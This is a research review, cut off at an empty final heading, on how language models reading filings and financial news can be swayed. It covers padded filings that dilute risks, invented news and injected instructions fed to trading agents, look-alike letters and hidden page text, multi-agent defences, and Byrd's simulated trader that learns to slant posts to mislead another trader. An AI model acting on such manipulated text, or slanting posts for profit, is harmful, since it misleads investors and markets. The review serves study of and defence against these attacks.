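A company doesn't have to reword bad news if it can reduce the news's influence on the final judgment. In *Reading Is Not Using*, a draft they mark as very preliminary, Liu and Liu (2026) tested whether a fact that a model can find in a filing also affects the model's investment advice.

The researchers took the annual reports of twelve US companies and wrote a risk paragraph for each, such as one about a loan condition that the company was close to breaching or the cost of a legal settlement. They placed the paragraph in a condensed filing of about 2,000 tokens, then added unrelated accounting and legal text until the document reached 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. The extra text was irrelevant to the company, so a good reader's response to the risk should have stayed the same.

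The model judged each document with the risk paragraph and with five neutral paragraphs of equal length in its place. The influence of the risk at length ℓ is

$$U(\ell) = D(T,\ell) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} D(N_m,\ell)$$

where *D* is the model's judgment, *T* the version with the risk and *N*₁ to *N*₅ the neutral versions. If a model gives a 40% probability to "sell" with the risk paragraph and an average of 36.8% without it, the influence is 3.2 percentage points. Inserting any paragraph can move the output slightly, so Liu and Liu also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company to find out how large an effect has to be before it means anything.

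| Model | Judgment | Influence at 2,000 tokens | Influence at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probability of "sell" | 1.6 points | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B (base version) | Probability of "sell" | 3.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Probability of "sell" | 10.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Qwen3.8-max | Stated probability of default | 6.1 points | 3.2 points |

In separate prompts, Liu and Liu asked the models about the risk described in the document. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly for all twelve companies at every length, including 128,000 tokens, where the risk had no more influence on its advice than an irrelevant paragraph. Qwen3.8-max, a commercial model, gave answers that were 77% complete at the shortest length and 74% at the longest. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap commercial model, had trouble finding the risk, succeeding for seven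 of the twelve companies at 128,000 tokens. Even for this model, the risk's influence on its advice fell further than its ability to find the risk, to 18% of the influence measured in the short document.

The results for the better models are less alarming than the paper's title. With the full-length document, Qwen3.5-27B still responded about as strongly as the 9-billion-parameter model did with the short one. The fall for Qwen3.8-max could be due to chance, since the test covered only twelve companies. Liu and Liu also wrote seven versions of each risk, from almost harmless to near default. As the document grew, the difference between the 9-billion-parameter model's responses to the mildest and worst versions shrank from 23 points to 4, though it still put most pairs in the right order. For Qwen3.8-max, the difference stayed at 88% of its original size. A serious risk would therefore probably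 still affect a strong model's response, though a moderate one might be easier to miss.

Real disclosures gave a similar result. Liu and Liu took twenty complete annual reports and replaced one disclosure in each with neutral text. For the most capable open model, the disclosure's influence averaged 3.7 points in a short excerpt, though this could be chance. For the sixteen disclosures that were clearly bad news, the average was 4.2 points and statistically significant. In the complete filings, the average influence was zero, even though the model could state the facts in all twenty. Some of this fall may be justified, because a complete filing also contains good reasons to worry less about a particular risk. The tests with unrelated text rule out that explanation, and the real filings make it less likely that the effect comes from the artificial documents.

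Liu and Liu examined the internals of the 9-billion model to find out why. The model can look up individual earlier tokens through attention, and it also updates a fixed-size summary of the text as it reads. When the researchers replaced this summary with one from a document without the risk, about 65% of the risk's influence disappeared, although the model could still look up the paragraph. Blocking all attention to the paragraph removed 44% to 48%. The two effects overlap, so the percentages needn't add up to 100%.

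However long the document was, the model still had a clear internal record of the risk at the point where it had read it. A question that names the risk can direct the model to that point. "Should an investor buy or sell?" doesn't name it, so the risk competes with the rest of the document for the model's attention. This is why companies could target emphasis even when the model's comprehension is good. The questions in a comprehension test name the fact directly. With an open question, the fact competes with whatever else the company chose to include.

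### Length, position and repetition

Putting bad news far from the end of the document, where the model makes its decision, doesn't seem to help a company much. In 8,000-token documents, Liu and Liu moved the risk paragraph from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question, and its influence on the 9-billion-parameter model hardly changed. When they kept the distance at 1,000 tokens and lengthened the document to 32,000, the influence fell by 0.8 points. Total length mattered more than distance in these tests, so padding a filing could weaken a disclosure even if it stays the same distance from the end.

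This contradicts the view, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings*, that AI makes the push for shorter company documents increasingly irrelevant. A document's length may matter less when a model is searching for a fact, but it may still affect how much weight the model gives that fact.

Adding similar-sounding text may weaken a disclosed risk's influence more than adding unrelated text. With 2,000 tokens of other companies' risk disclosures added, the risk's influence on Qwen3.8-max was 3.7 points, compared with 5.5 for unrelated text. With 8,000 tokens of these disclosures, it was −4.3, so the risk made the model consider a default less likely. The 9-billion-parameter model showed no such pattern, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. If it holds, a filing full of standard warnings might weaken the effect of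 the one that matters.

Repeating a risk increases its influence, but only slightly. Four copies of the risk paragraph had more influence than one, yet at 128,000 tokens they had less than a third of the influence of a single copy in the short document. A company could repeat its good news instead, but Liu and Liu tested only risks, so nobody knows whether good news loses influence at the same rate. Hu and Zhao's false ratings suggest that a prominent conclusion can be powerful, but their reports were much shorter than a full filing.

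One result doesn't fit the claim that position is unimportant. The risk made the assistant-trained version of the 9-billion-parameter model 3 to 5 points *less* likely to recommend selling when the unrelated text came first, at 8,000 tokens and above. When that text came last, the risk made it 1 to 2 points more likely to recommend selling. Liu and Liu have no explanation. No other model in the set shows this pattern, but people might actually use this version, unlike the base model used in most of the tests.

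Position can also matter because the software around a model may cut text before the model reads it. Wang and colleagues limited each filing to 12,000 words, shortening very long ones by removing a passage from the middle and keeping the last 2,000 words. That was a reasonable way to run thousands of filings through small models, but a company that learned a large fund used a similar rule could put its bad news in the part that would be removed.

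### Changing how the model reads

Many systems split a long filing into parts, summarise each part and make the decision from the summaries. When Liu and Liu tried this with the 9-billion model, the risk had no influence at any length, even when the whole document fitted into one part. This was because the model had a limited number of tokens for its summaries and used them on revenue, expenses and cash from the start of each part. The risk was missing from the summaries in all 24 cases with short documents, and for all twelve companies with complete annual reports.

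Changing where information appears is therefore a more realistic way to sway this kind of system than a model that reads the full text. A paragraph near the end of a section may never reach the notes, and a company can guess that the software divides a filing at its section headings. Better summaries would reduce this risk, and more room for notes might be enough to remove it. Liu and Liu tested one plain version of the system, and a fund could build a better one.

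Summaries can also change the tone of what they keep. *Bloated Disclosures* (2023) found that GPT-3.5's summaries made positive documents more positive and negative ones more negative. An investor who reads only the summary of a positive filing might then get a rosier account than the company wrote. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models may change the tone less.

Repeating the risk paragraph word for word just before the question had little effect, at 1.3 points in the 128,000-token documents. None of Qwen3.8-max's reasoning settings restored the risk's influence at that length, and at 2,000 tokens reasoning reduced it from 5.5 points to between 0.7 and 1.9. This drop could be a failure, or the model may have considered the risk and correctly decided that it was minor. The experiment can show that a fact's influence fell, but it has no right answer for judging how much influence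 the fact should have had.

The method that worked was to ask the model about the specific risk first, then put its short answer next to the investment question, with the filing still available. At 128,000 tokens, this raised the influence from 0.4 to 8.5 points, and the advice moved in the expected direction for all twelve companies. A summary the researchers wrote worked equally well, so the model doesn't have to produce the answer. With complete annual reports, the influence rose from about zero to 4.3 points.

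The same step raised the influence in the short documents from 3.2 points to 12.6. The model may have started to give the risk too much weight, because being asked about a risk suggests that it is important. An investor who asks only about dangers could get advice that is too pessimistic, and one who asks about growth plans might get advice that is too optimistic.

The investor also has to know what to ask. A standard list of questions could cover loan conditions, lawsuits and dependence on a few large customers in every filing, but it would miss a problem that nobody had thought to include. The company usually knows about such a problem first.

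## Experiments with false, altered or hidden text in trading systems

A company that describes a loss cheerfully or moves it to page 60 has still disclosed it. Other experiments use text that states something false or contains something that software reads and people can't see. A model that acts on a false report may have understood it correctly, so these experiments mostly test whether models check what they read. They are still relevant to wording because some keep the false claim the same and change only its presentation.

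### Invented news and injected instructions

The largest of these experiments is Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes*, which covers about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 US stocks. The main trading agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and was instructed to follow price trends. For each decision, it received recent prices, technical indicators (statistics calculated from past prices), its current holdings and some news. It answered with "buy", "sell" or "hold" and a number of shares.

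The researchers added one short text to the news and counted it as a success if the action or the number of shares changed. They also ran the unaltered news ten more times for each stock. The decision never changed in those 150 runs, so random variation can't explain the results.

| Added text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A false event, such as the chief executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
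| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A few selected indicators, presented as all that matters | 52.5% |
| A claim that sentiment has turned, with no facts | 50.7% |
| Instructions to break the trading rules | 13.8% |

The first five rows average 62%, more than four times the rate for injected instructions. Leaving out the instructions that tried to misuse tools the agent didn't have raises that rate to 16.2%. Wang and Saxena explain the gap by noting that an order to ignore the trading rules conflicts with the agent's instructions, whereas a report of an arrest is the kind of input it should use.

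The claim that sentiment has turned is the closest to spin, and it changed half of the decisions. That figure may be too high, because the researchers didn't test a harmless added paragraph for comparison, and Khaybullina's best model responded even to an irrelevant detail about an office. In a separate test of 22 invented events, upbeat or gloomy narratives changed only 26% of decisions, compared with 67% for regulatory news. The changes caused by these narratives went in the intended direction 52% of the time, about what chance would produce, compared with 87% for all events together. Vague mood may therefore change this agent's decisions without moving them in the intended direction, though the 52% is based on only about 23 changed decisions.

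Success also depended on what the agent would otherwise have done. Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when it would have held, but only 12% when it would have bought. False good news worked better than false bad news in every matched pair. For example, an invented earnings beat changed 71% of decisions, while an invented miss changed 22%. The agent usually owned no shares, so bad news often only reinforced a decision to do nothing. A low success rate for bad news therefore doesn't mean that the agent treated it as false.

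### A named source and a sense of urgency

Two false reports of about 30 words changed the decision for all 15 stocks in all ten runs. One said that the chief executive had been arrested overnight, and the other that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue.

Wang and Saxena then varied the phrasing of five false reports, one feature at a time. Removing either the source ("federal investigators" or "trading halt") or the urgency ("BREAKING" or "this morning") from the arrest report reduced its success rate from 100% to 0%. Hedges such as "unconfirmed reports suggest" cut success rates by 60% to 80%. Length made little difference.

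The fall to 0% may not apply more widely, because it comes from one report about one stock, with five runs per version. The agent's answers barely vary between runs, so the five runs are close to a single observation. The edits also removed some information. A trading halt is an event in itself, and "this morning" suggests that the share price may not yet reflect the news, so a careful reader should react a little less without these details. If the evidence was only just strong enough to make the agent trade, that small reduction could change every answer. The result therefore doesn't establish that form matters more than content.

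It is still good evidence that mentioning a source can decide a trade even when the agent cannot check the source. The attacker had only typed the words "federal investigators". A human trader might be impressed by the same words, but could look for a second report before selling. Hu and Zhao's false analyst ratings worked in a similar way. But Wang and Saxena cite a study in which models made forecasts from planted news articles, and the claimed publisher made no difference.

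A company's press release comes from a named source and is usually new, so it already has the cues that an anonymous poster has to imitate. An agent that relies on text with these cues would probably accept a company's own claims easily, though none of these experiments tested that.

False reports that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions, so the agent did take into account which company a report was about. The strongest false reports still succeeded every time when the researchers added up to 240 ordinary headlines. Liu and Liu found that padding weakened a risk's influence, but an arrest is more dramatic than most of their risks, and 240 headlines are much shorter than a 128,000-token filing. The extra headlines also came from a pool of only twelve, and none contradicted the false report.

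### Stronger models and the place of the false text

The invented indicators and the conclusion attributed to several sources did not change GPT-4o's decisions, probably because real indicators in the same prompt contradicted them. False events changed 93% of its decisions, and nothing in the prompt contradicted an invented arrest, for example. False events changed fewer of GPT-5's decisions (43%), and only for the three stocks it already favoured, not the two it would otherwise have held off trading. But the invented indicators changed 60% of GPT-5's decisions. These comparisons used five stocks and three runs per text, so the figure for indicators comes from only 15 runs per model.

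In most of these tests, the false text came after the real news, under a marker that flagged it as adversarial. The researchers also tried it as an ordinary first headline with no marker. The attack's success rate rose from 0% to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from 67% to 72%. The test changed the marker and the position together, so it can't separate their effects. Even so, a model that looks immune when a benchmark flags the false text may be misled when the same text appears as ordinary news.

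### Detecting an alteration with and without the original

A model is more likely to catch a false statement when it can compare that statement with a true one. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RFC-BENCH, which contains 1,826 pairs of original and altered paragraphs of financial news from 2025. GPT-4.1 wrote the alterations and financial experts reviewed them.

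| Alteration | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 532 | A share that rose by 5% now fell by 5% |
| Number | 703 | Revenue growth of 8% becomes 28% |
| Sentiment | 253 | A possible loss becomes a possible bankruptcy |
| Cause | 338 | Higher material costs replace tariffs as the reason for lower profits |

In the first task, a model read one paragraph and decided whether it contained misinformation. The 15 models were right 45% to 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 45.7%. Giving the models a few worked examples beforehand raised the best score only to 58.4%.

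In the second task, a model saw both versions and had to identify the type of alteration. GPT-5 Mini scored 97.7%, GPT-4.1 96.9% and GPT-5.2 96.8%, but the smallest Llama model scored 57.5%. The task was also easier because one paragraph was always false, so the model didn't have to decide whether anything was wrong. The gap between scores on the two tasks therefore overstates how much the original would help a model that had to decide this.

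The first task is also partly impossible, because a single paragraph may contain nothing to show that revenue grew by 8% and not 28%. A finance professional who tried the task on 80 paragraphs scored 50% on altered numbers, 90% on altered directions and 80% on altered sentiment, for 71.5% overall. A finance student scored 57.5%. The comparison is rough because it includes only two people, but it suggests that some alterations leave clues the models miss.

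The models' mistakes also suggest that they rely on surface form. Jiang and colleagues describe a model that accepted invented McDonald's figures in a story written like a Reuters report. In another case, a model rejected a genuine forecast about Tesla because the forecast lacked explicit verification.

Altered sentiment is the category closest to strategic wording, and people found it the hardest to judge. Two annotators agreed on whether a rewrite followed the rules in 85% of these cases, compared with 94% across all categories. The examples also blur the line between tone and fact, since "bankruptcy" is both a gloomier word than "loss" and a stronger factual claim.

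An investor who gives a model only a press release is setting it a task similar to the first. Adding the company's accounts and last year's report lets the model compare the release with them, although it would still have to detect any discrepancy without being told to look for one.

### Text that people can't see

A person who checks the news before a model trades on it might catch a false headline, but not a change they can't see on the screen. Rizvani and colleagues tested two such changes. One replaced letters in a company's name with near-identical letters from another alphabet, so that software might fail to match the headline to the stock. The other added a clause about losses and layoffs to the web page's code without displaying it on the page.

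Their simulated system traded ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025, starting with $1 million. It combined a price forecast with a seven-day average of headline sentiment. When FinBERT scored the sentiment and there was no attack, the system returned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for the price forecast alone. Each attack altered the headlines about one stock on one day. The researchers repeated the simulation for each stock on each day it was in the news.

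With FinBERT, the look-alike letters stopped the system from matching 99% of the headlines and reduced the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points. The hidden clause reversed the sentiment of 66% of headlines and reduced the return by an average of 3.2 points. The worst loss was 17.7 points.

These losses are large for a change to one day's headlines. A different trade on one day changes what the system can afford the next day, so the effect of a small disturbance can grow over the following months. It can also grow in the investor's favour, and one attack with look-alike letters raised the return by 4.6 points. The two alterations had their worst result on the same day for the same stock, with identical losses, although one removed news and the other added bad news. The timing of the disturbance may therefore have mattered more than the text. A simulation that changed one trade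 at random would help to separate the effect of timing from that of the text, but the researchers don't report one.

They tested ten models in all, including these:

| Model | Headlines matched, clean text | Headlines matched, look-alike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% | 86.4% |
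| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% |
| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 84.0% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted best, but o3 Pro, a version that uses more computation, did much worse. Reasoning ability alone therefore doesn't explain the differences in resistance. On clean headlines, o3 was less profitable than the finance model FinLLaMA, returning 16.8% compared with 19.5%.

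The published average trading losses range from 0.5 points for o3 to about 4 for FinGPT, but the figures for the nine models other than FinBERT look doubtful. For all nine, the share of days on which look-alike letters affected trading equals the fall in matching accuracy, to within rounding. There is no obvious reason for the two to be equal, since one is a share of days and the other a share of headlines. The hidden-clause results also look doubtful, because the clause reversed far more headlines for o3 Pro than for GPT-4o but affected o3 Pro's trading on fewer days (51% against 60%).

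### Cleaning the text

Rizvani and colleagues wrote a filter that changes look-alike letters back to ordinary ones before the model reads the headline. It stopped their attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. But it recognises only the substitutions on its list, and some characters that could serve as substitutes also have legitimate uses in headlines, so replacing them everywhere would damage genuine news.

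Hidden text is harder to remove because there are many ways to make text in a file unreadable to people, and a filter for one may miss the others. The researchers recommend that news suppliers keep both the raw file and an image of the page as people see it, so that an investigator could compare them. An investor could also have software read the image instead of the file, but the researchers cite recent work that found this unreliable too.

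Cleaning restores the text that a person would see, but any false statements in that text remain, and the reader still has to decide whether to believe them.

### A trader that writes its own posts

In the experiments above, researchers chose the misleading text. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, tested whether a program could discover the benefit of slanted text by itself. At each step, a simulated trader chose how many shares to buy or sell and how positive or negative a social media post to publish. A Llama 3.2 model wrote the post. The trader learned by trial and error, and its only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio.

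About once a minute, a second trader read a sample of posts, including the first trader's. It classified their sentiment with RoBERTa and traded in the prevailing direction. The simulation replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund over five days.

When the first trader could post, its average profit rose by 50%, from about $533 to $803 per session. The second trader's average loss grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the first trader learned to slant its posts for profit, although its goal did not mention deception.

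The amounts make this less certain. The second trader lost only about $2.50 more, while the first gained $270 more, so nearly all of that gain must have come from elsewhere. The second trader's orders might have moved prices in a way that let the first profit from the replayed orders, which couldn't react. But the first trader's results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about $1,600 to $2,500 for seven of the nine securities, and Byrd reports no significance test. It would have been more direct evidence to show that the posts became more positive when the trader wanted to sell.

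The simulation also tested the first trader on the same hour of data it had trained on, and the second trader never learned to distrust the posts. Frankel and Kartik's theory suggests that a reader who could learn would give the posts less weight. A company that tests drafts against a sentiment model does a simpler version of what the first trader did, and it too could end up with slanted text without intending to deceive anyone.

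### Whether several models catch more than one

Some trading systems divide the work among several models, so that one can check the information another has used. Wang and Saxena tested three such arrangements on eight stocks. The last column compares each arrangement's decisions with those it made on unaltered news, which is the fairer test.

| Arrangement | Changed from a single model's decision | Changed from its own decision |
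|---|---|---|
| One model | 75% | – |
| A news analyst, then a risk evaluator, then a trader | 28.5% | 31.0% |
| Three specialists report to an aggregator, which advises a trader | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| Three analysts debate for two rounds, then a trader decides | 74.5% | 83.5% |

The false claim appeared in at least one intermediate report in every run, whatever the arrangement. With an aggregator, the trader received a hedged summary that put the claim beside other evidence, and usually didn't act on the claim. In the debate, the analysts repeated the claim to one another until it looked like a consensus.

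The aggregator cut the success rate of false events from 100% to 12%, but it may also make the trader ignore real events, a problem the test couldn't detect. A true report of an arrest could use exactly the same words as a false one, so if the trader ignores most false reports without outside evidence, it will probably ignore most true ones too. The researchers report almost no harm to ordinary trading, but only one of the eight stocks led to a trade on unaltered news, and that news didn't test how the trader responds to a real shock.

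Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic, concluding in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* that no arrangement is inherently robust. They tested a team of analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager on four stocks and bitcoin in the first quarter of 2026. The trader and the risk manager ran on GPT-4.1, and the analysts on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The attacker altered 10% of the news or social media posts that the team read. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the final decision to the one the attacker wanted.

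Fabricated news succeeded on 19% to 22% of the days when the team would have decided otherwise. Instructions added to social media posts succeeded on 24% to 30% of those days. This ranking is the reverse of Wang and Saxena's, but the difference between the two attacks was not statistically significant. The two attacks also reached the team through different analysts, and the team could discuss what it had read before anyone traded.

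When the attacker instead gave false instructions directly to the risk manager, which made the final decision, the success rate was 95% to 99%. An outsider who can only publish text wouldn't have that access. The result suggests that giving one model the final decision is risky, since it can undo all the earlier checks. Changing a decision didn't necessarily lose money, though. The typical successful attack on the risk manager changed the value of a $100,000 portfolio by $0.

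Na and colleagues also found that majority voting helps only while most voters are unaffected. If every analyst reads the same false report, three votes may be little better than one. According to Wang and Saxena's summary, a third study, *Contagion*, found that the right structure and instructions for a coordinator could reduce the effect of misleading social posts. An extra model is most likely to help if it has different information, such as the company's accounts.

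### From the laboratory to real systems

Agents like these are now used beyond research. In 2026, the US broker Robinhood began a trial that lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed. Wang and Saxena, however, wrote their agent themselves in 130 lines of code and put the false text straight into its prompt. In real trading, a false post would first have to get past whatever ranks and filters the news, and the account might limit the size of each trade or require the owner's approval.

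Rizvani and colleagues studied a path from text to model that looks somewhat more realistic. They found that three of four popular programs for collecting web text kept hidden text, and none corrected look-alike letters by default. They also judged three trading platforms vulnerable. But 59% of the 27 finance professionals they surveyed said that data providers prepare the news for trading models, and the researchers don't know whether those providers clean it. Most respondents called it "somewhat realistic" that manipulated news could cause a bad trade, and a third called it "very realistic". Only 27 of the 83 people invited took part, so they may have been unusually interested in the problem.

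Systems that control digital wallets have lost real money. Na and colleagues cite a six-figure loss in which adversarial input led an agent to send funds to an attacker. That case is closer to theft than to a company influencing its own share price.

None of these studies documents a real case of hidden text in a company filing. Rizvani and colleagues quote a 2022 hypothesis by Boucher and colleagues that a dishonest company could mask bad news so that analysts' search engines miss it. Rizvani and colleagues studied headlines and didn't search filings, so their work can't rule out real cases. A search would be feasible, because filings stay public and a program could compare the text in each file with the text on the displayed page. Hidden text is also riskier for a company than for an anonymous poster, because anyone who found it years later would know whose filing it was.

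## What companies and markets have done outside the laboratory

Companies have changed their wording for software at least once. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that after Loughran and McDonald published their list of negative words in 2011, companies with more automated readers cut their use of those words more than other companies did. It is much less clear that companies have adapted to software that reads words in context.

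### Estimating how many readers are machines

Investors don't disclose which filings they read with software, so Cao and colleagues used download records from EDGAR, the US regulator's website for company filings, which logged the internet address behind every request. They counted a download as a machine download if it came from a known web crawler or from an address that downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. By this measure, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%. Five of the ten investment institutions with the most machine downloads were quantitative hedge funds, including Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

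The researchers estimated how much machine readership a company could expect for its next filing from past downloads, which the company can know about. They averaged the number of machine downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters, counting only downloads in the first week after each filing appeared, and took the logarithm of that average.

A program can download a filing without anyone using the text, so Cao and colleagues call the measure an upper bound. The public log also stopped in June 2017. For later years they used two substitutes:

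- **AI ownership.** The share of the company that belongs to investment firms that had advertised AI-related jobs in the previous five years.
- **AI talent supply.** The share of working-age people with information technology degrees in the states where the company's investors have their headquarters.

The second substitute is a very indirect stand-in for an AI reading a filing. But it is less likely to reflect something about the company itself, because most investors chose their headquarters before they had any use for AI.

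Companies whose filings were downloaded more often by machines also formatted them so that software could extract tables and numbers more easily. This formatting is an adaptation to machines too, but it helps the reader.

### Fewer words from the new list

If companies used the Loughran-McDonald list as a guide, those with many machine readers should have cut the listed words most, and only after the list came out. Cao and colleagues tested this on about 158,500 filings from 2004 to 2016, leaving out 2011 itself, with the regression

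$$N_{i,t} = \beta_1\,(M_{i,t} \times \text{Post}_t) + \beta_2\,M_{i,t} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here *N* is the number of listed words per 100 words in company *i*'s filing at time *t*, *M* is expected machine readership, and Post is 1 from 2012 onwards and 0 before 2011. The controls include company size, profitability, recent share returns and downloads by people. The coefficient β₂ measures how the use of listed words varied with expected machine readership before the list came out, and β₁ measures how much that relationship changed afterwards.

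They ran the same regression on the older Harvard list of negative words. A company with better news should use fewer negative words of every kind, so a drop in the use of words from both lists would suggest that results had improved. If only the words on the new list became less common, that would suggest that the writers had reacted to the list.

The table converts the coefficients into words per 10,000. It shows the extra change after 2011 for a one-standard-deviation increase in expected machine readership, or about six times as many machine downloads.

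| Word list | Average use | Extra change, comparing companies within an industry | Extra change, comparing each company with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughran-McDonald negative words | 163 | −11 | −9 |
| Harvard negative words | 404 | +2 (not significant) | +5 |

The fall is 5% to 7% of the average use of words on the new list. Use of Harvard words did not fall, and it rose slightly when the researchers compared each company with itself. Some writers may have replaced words on the new list with negative words found only on the old Harvard list.

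The timing also fits. Until the dictionary paper was published in 2011, the gap between the two word counts moved in parallel for the third of filings with the most expected machine readers and the third with the fewest. After that, the two groups diverged. A coincidence seems unlikely, because a journal's publication date has little to do with what companies are doing that year. But a draft of the paper had been online since 2009, so 2011 is not a perfectly clean dividing line.

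Cao and colleagues present the Harvard list as a measure of what human readers find negative, but researchers had been counting its words with software for years. The comparison is therefore between an old public list and a new one that suited financial text better. It still supports their main conclusion, because a writer trying to sound better to people would have had no reason to start avoiding the new list's words specifically.

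The individual words are harder to interpret. Among words that only the new list treats as negative, use fell most for "restructuring", "termination", "restatement" and "declined". The first three can name events, which probably became less common as the financial crisis receded. This comparison also covers all companies, not only those with many machine readers. The main result barely changed when the researchers controlled for misstatements, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives. They also mention a control for restructuring, but it doesn't appear in the results table for this check, even though "restructuring" is the word whose use fell most.

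The average benefit to a company was probably tiny. The negative-word score fell by about 0.15 standard deviations after 2011. Even if wording alone produced the correlation of −0.021 that Loughran and McDonald found between the score and returns, a fall of that size would raise returns by only about 0.003 standard deviations. A company that thought a particular fund would trade on the score might have expected a larger gain, and rewording a report takes little effort.

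Companies that needed outside money seem to have adjusted their wording more. For the quarter of companies with the largest increase in new borrowing and share sales, the coefficient for the gap between the two lists was −0.102, compared with −0.075 for the rest, though the difference is only weakly significant.

Cao and colleagues also found that the dictionary score predicted returns less well after 2011. The decline fits Frankel and Kartik's theory of gaming, but published trading signals often weaken because more investors trade on them, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

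### Whether companies adapted to BERT

Companies can easily avoid words on a list, but a classifier that uses context is harder to influence. In slides from 2022, Cao and colleagues give the example "The concern about a possible delay is unwarranted", which is reassuring even though most of its content words sound bad on their own. To get a better score from a model that interprets such sentences correctly, a company has to change what its sentences convey.

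The researchers used Google's release of BERT in 2018 as a second event. They used FinBERT, in the version by Yang, Uy and Huang, to label each sentence in the MD&A sections of annual reports, and calculated the share of negative sentences. They then compared filings from 2016 and 2017 with filings from 2019. Companies with more AI ownership reduced their share of negative sentences relative to other companies, and so did companies with a higher AI talent supply. Both results are statistically significant.

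The paper doesn't give the average share of negative sentences, but its other results allow a rough estimate of how much that share falls. One standard deviation of AI ownership seems to be about 5 to 7 percentage points of a company's shares. If the paper measures the share of negative sentences in percentage points, as it does for words, an increase of that size goes with a fall of 0.2 to 0.3 points, or about one fewer negative sentence in an MD&A of 400 sentences.

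There are several reasons to doubt that this was a response to BERT:

- **There was very little time.** The original BERT paper appeared in October 2018, and most US companies file their annual reports in February or March. Many of the 2019 filings therefore came out less than six months later. With only one year of filings after the event, a lasting change looks the same as an unusual year.
- **The measuring tool came later.** A company could apply the Loughran-McDonald list on the day it came out, whereas BERT needed further training before it could label sentiment. The FinBERT model in the test dates from 2020, so no company could have tested its 2019 filing on the published version.
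- **There is no equivalent of the Harvard list.** A fall in sentences that FinBERT labels negative could mean better results, better phrasing or the omission of bad news. The controls cover the company's size and past performance, but not everything that managers had to report.
- **Old habits could produce the same result.** FinBERT relies partly on words like "fell". A company that simply went on deleting dictionary words would probably also have fewer sentences that FinBERT labels negative. The regression doesn't control for the dictionary score, so it can't rule this out.

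The result also weakens when Cao and colleagues add the section of the annual report that describes the business. The AI talent coefficient shrinks from −0.98 to −0.58, and the AI ownership coefficient is then significant only at the 10% level. They call these results indistinguishable from the main ones, which seems to overstate the similarity.

The 2011 result is good evidence that companies respond to a known scoring rule. The BERT result could reflect a similar response to contextual classifiers, but it would look much the same if companies had not known about BERT. Neither test covers general-purpose models like GPT-4, since the data end in 2019.

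### Asking models whether companies wrote for models

More recent evidence on company filings is thinner. Keren Bar-Hava, a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes a test of 80 MD&A sections in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025). They come from 20 large US companies and cover 2021 to 2024. ChatGPT and Gemini read the full text of each and gave it two scores from 0 to 5:

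- **AI orientation** is higher for text with measurable statements, keywords, structured formatting, an impersonal tone and a consistent mood.
- **Manipulation exposure** is higher for text that is upbeat despite poor results, lacks performance figures, makes vague promises or repeats positive words too often.

Orientation scores rose steadily over the four years. Manipulation scores were significantly higher for companies with weak finances, such as a net loss or worsening cash flow. By 2024, more than 60% of the companies scored high on both. Bar-Hava concludes that companies are using a machine-friendly structure while also managing tone.

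A low score doesn't prove that a text is honest. Companies supposedly wrote these texts to sway models, and if the writing works as intended, the model scoring it should miss at least some of the manipulation. A high score means that the model detected an upbeat tone alongside poor results, and a model that can do this when asked may be hard to sway with the same text. But a model can identify something in a document and still not use it when giving investment advice, as Liu and Liu found with risks in long filings.

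The link between weak finances and manipulation is partly built into the score. One of the warning signs is upbeat language despite poor financial results, which a company with good results can't show. Even if every company wrote in the same upbeat style, those with losses would score higher. A fairer test would remove the financial results before the model scores the language, then check whether weak companies still score higher.

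The features of AI orientation, such as measurable statements and clear structure, also help human readers, and regulators have long asked for them. The first reports in the sample predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The rise could be part of a trend that began before language models, and ruling that out would require scores for much older filings.

Bar-Hava treats the close agreement between ChatGPT and Gemini as confirmation of the scores and their occasional disagreement as a useful warning sign, so no pattern of answers could count against the method. The two models may also make the same mistakes, so scores from people who didn't know the year or the company would be a better check. With only 20 companies, "more than 60%" can mean as few as 13.

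*More Than Human* reports that managers with stronger motives to mislead rely less on AI-written text. They may want to choose the exact wording themselves, or they may worry that generated text will sound generic. Either way, a tool that treats AI-written passages as a sign of manipulation could miss the companies that investors should worry about most.

### What advisers tell companies

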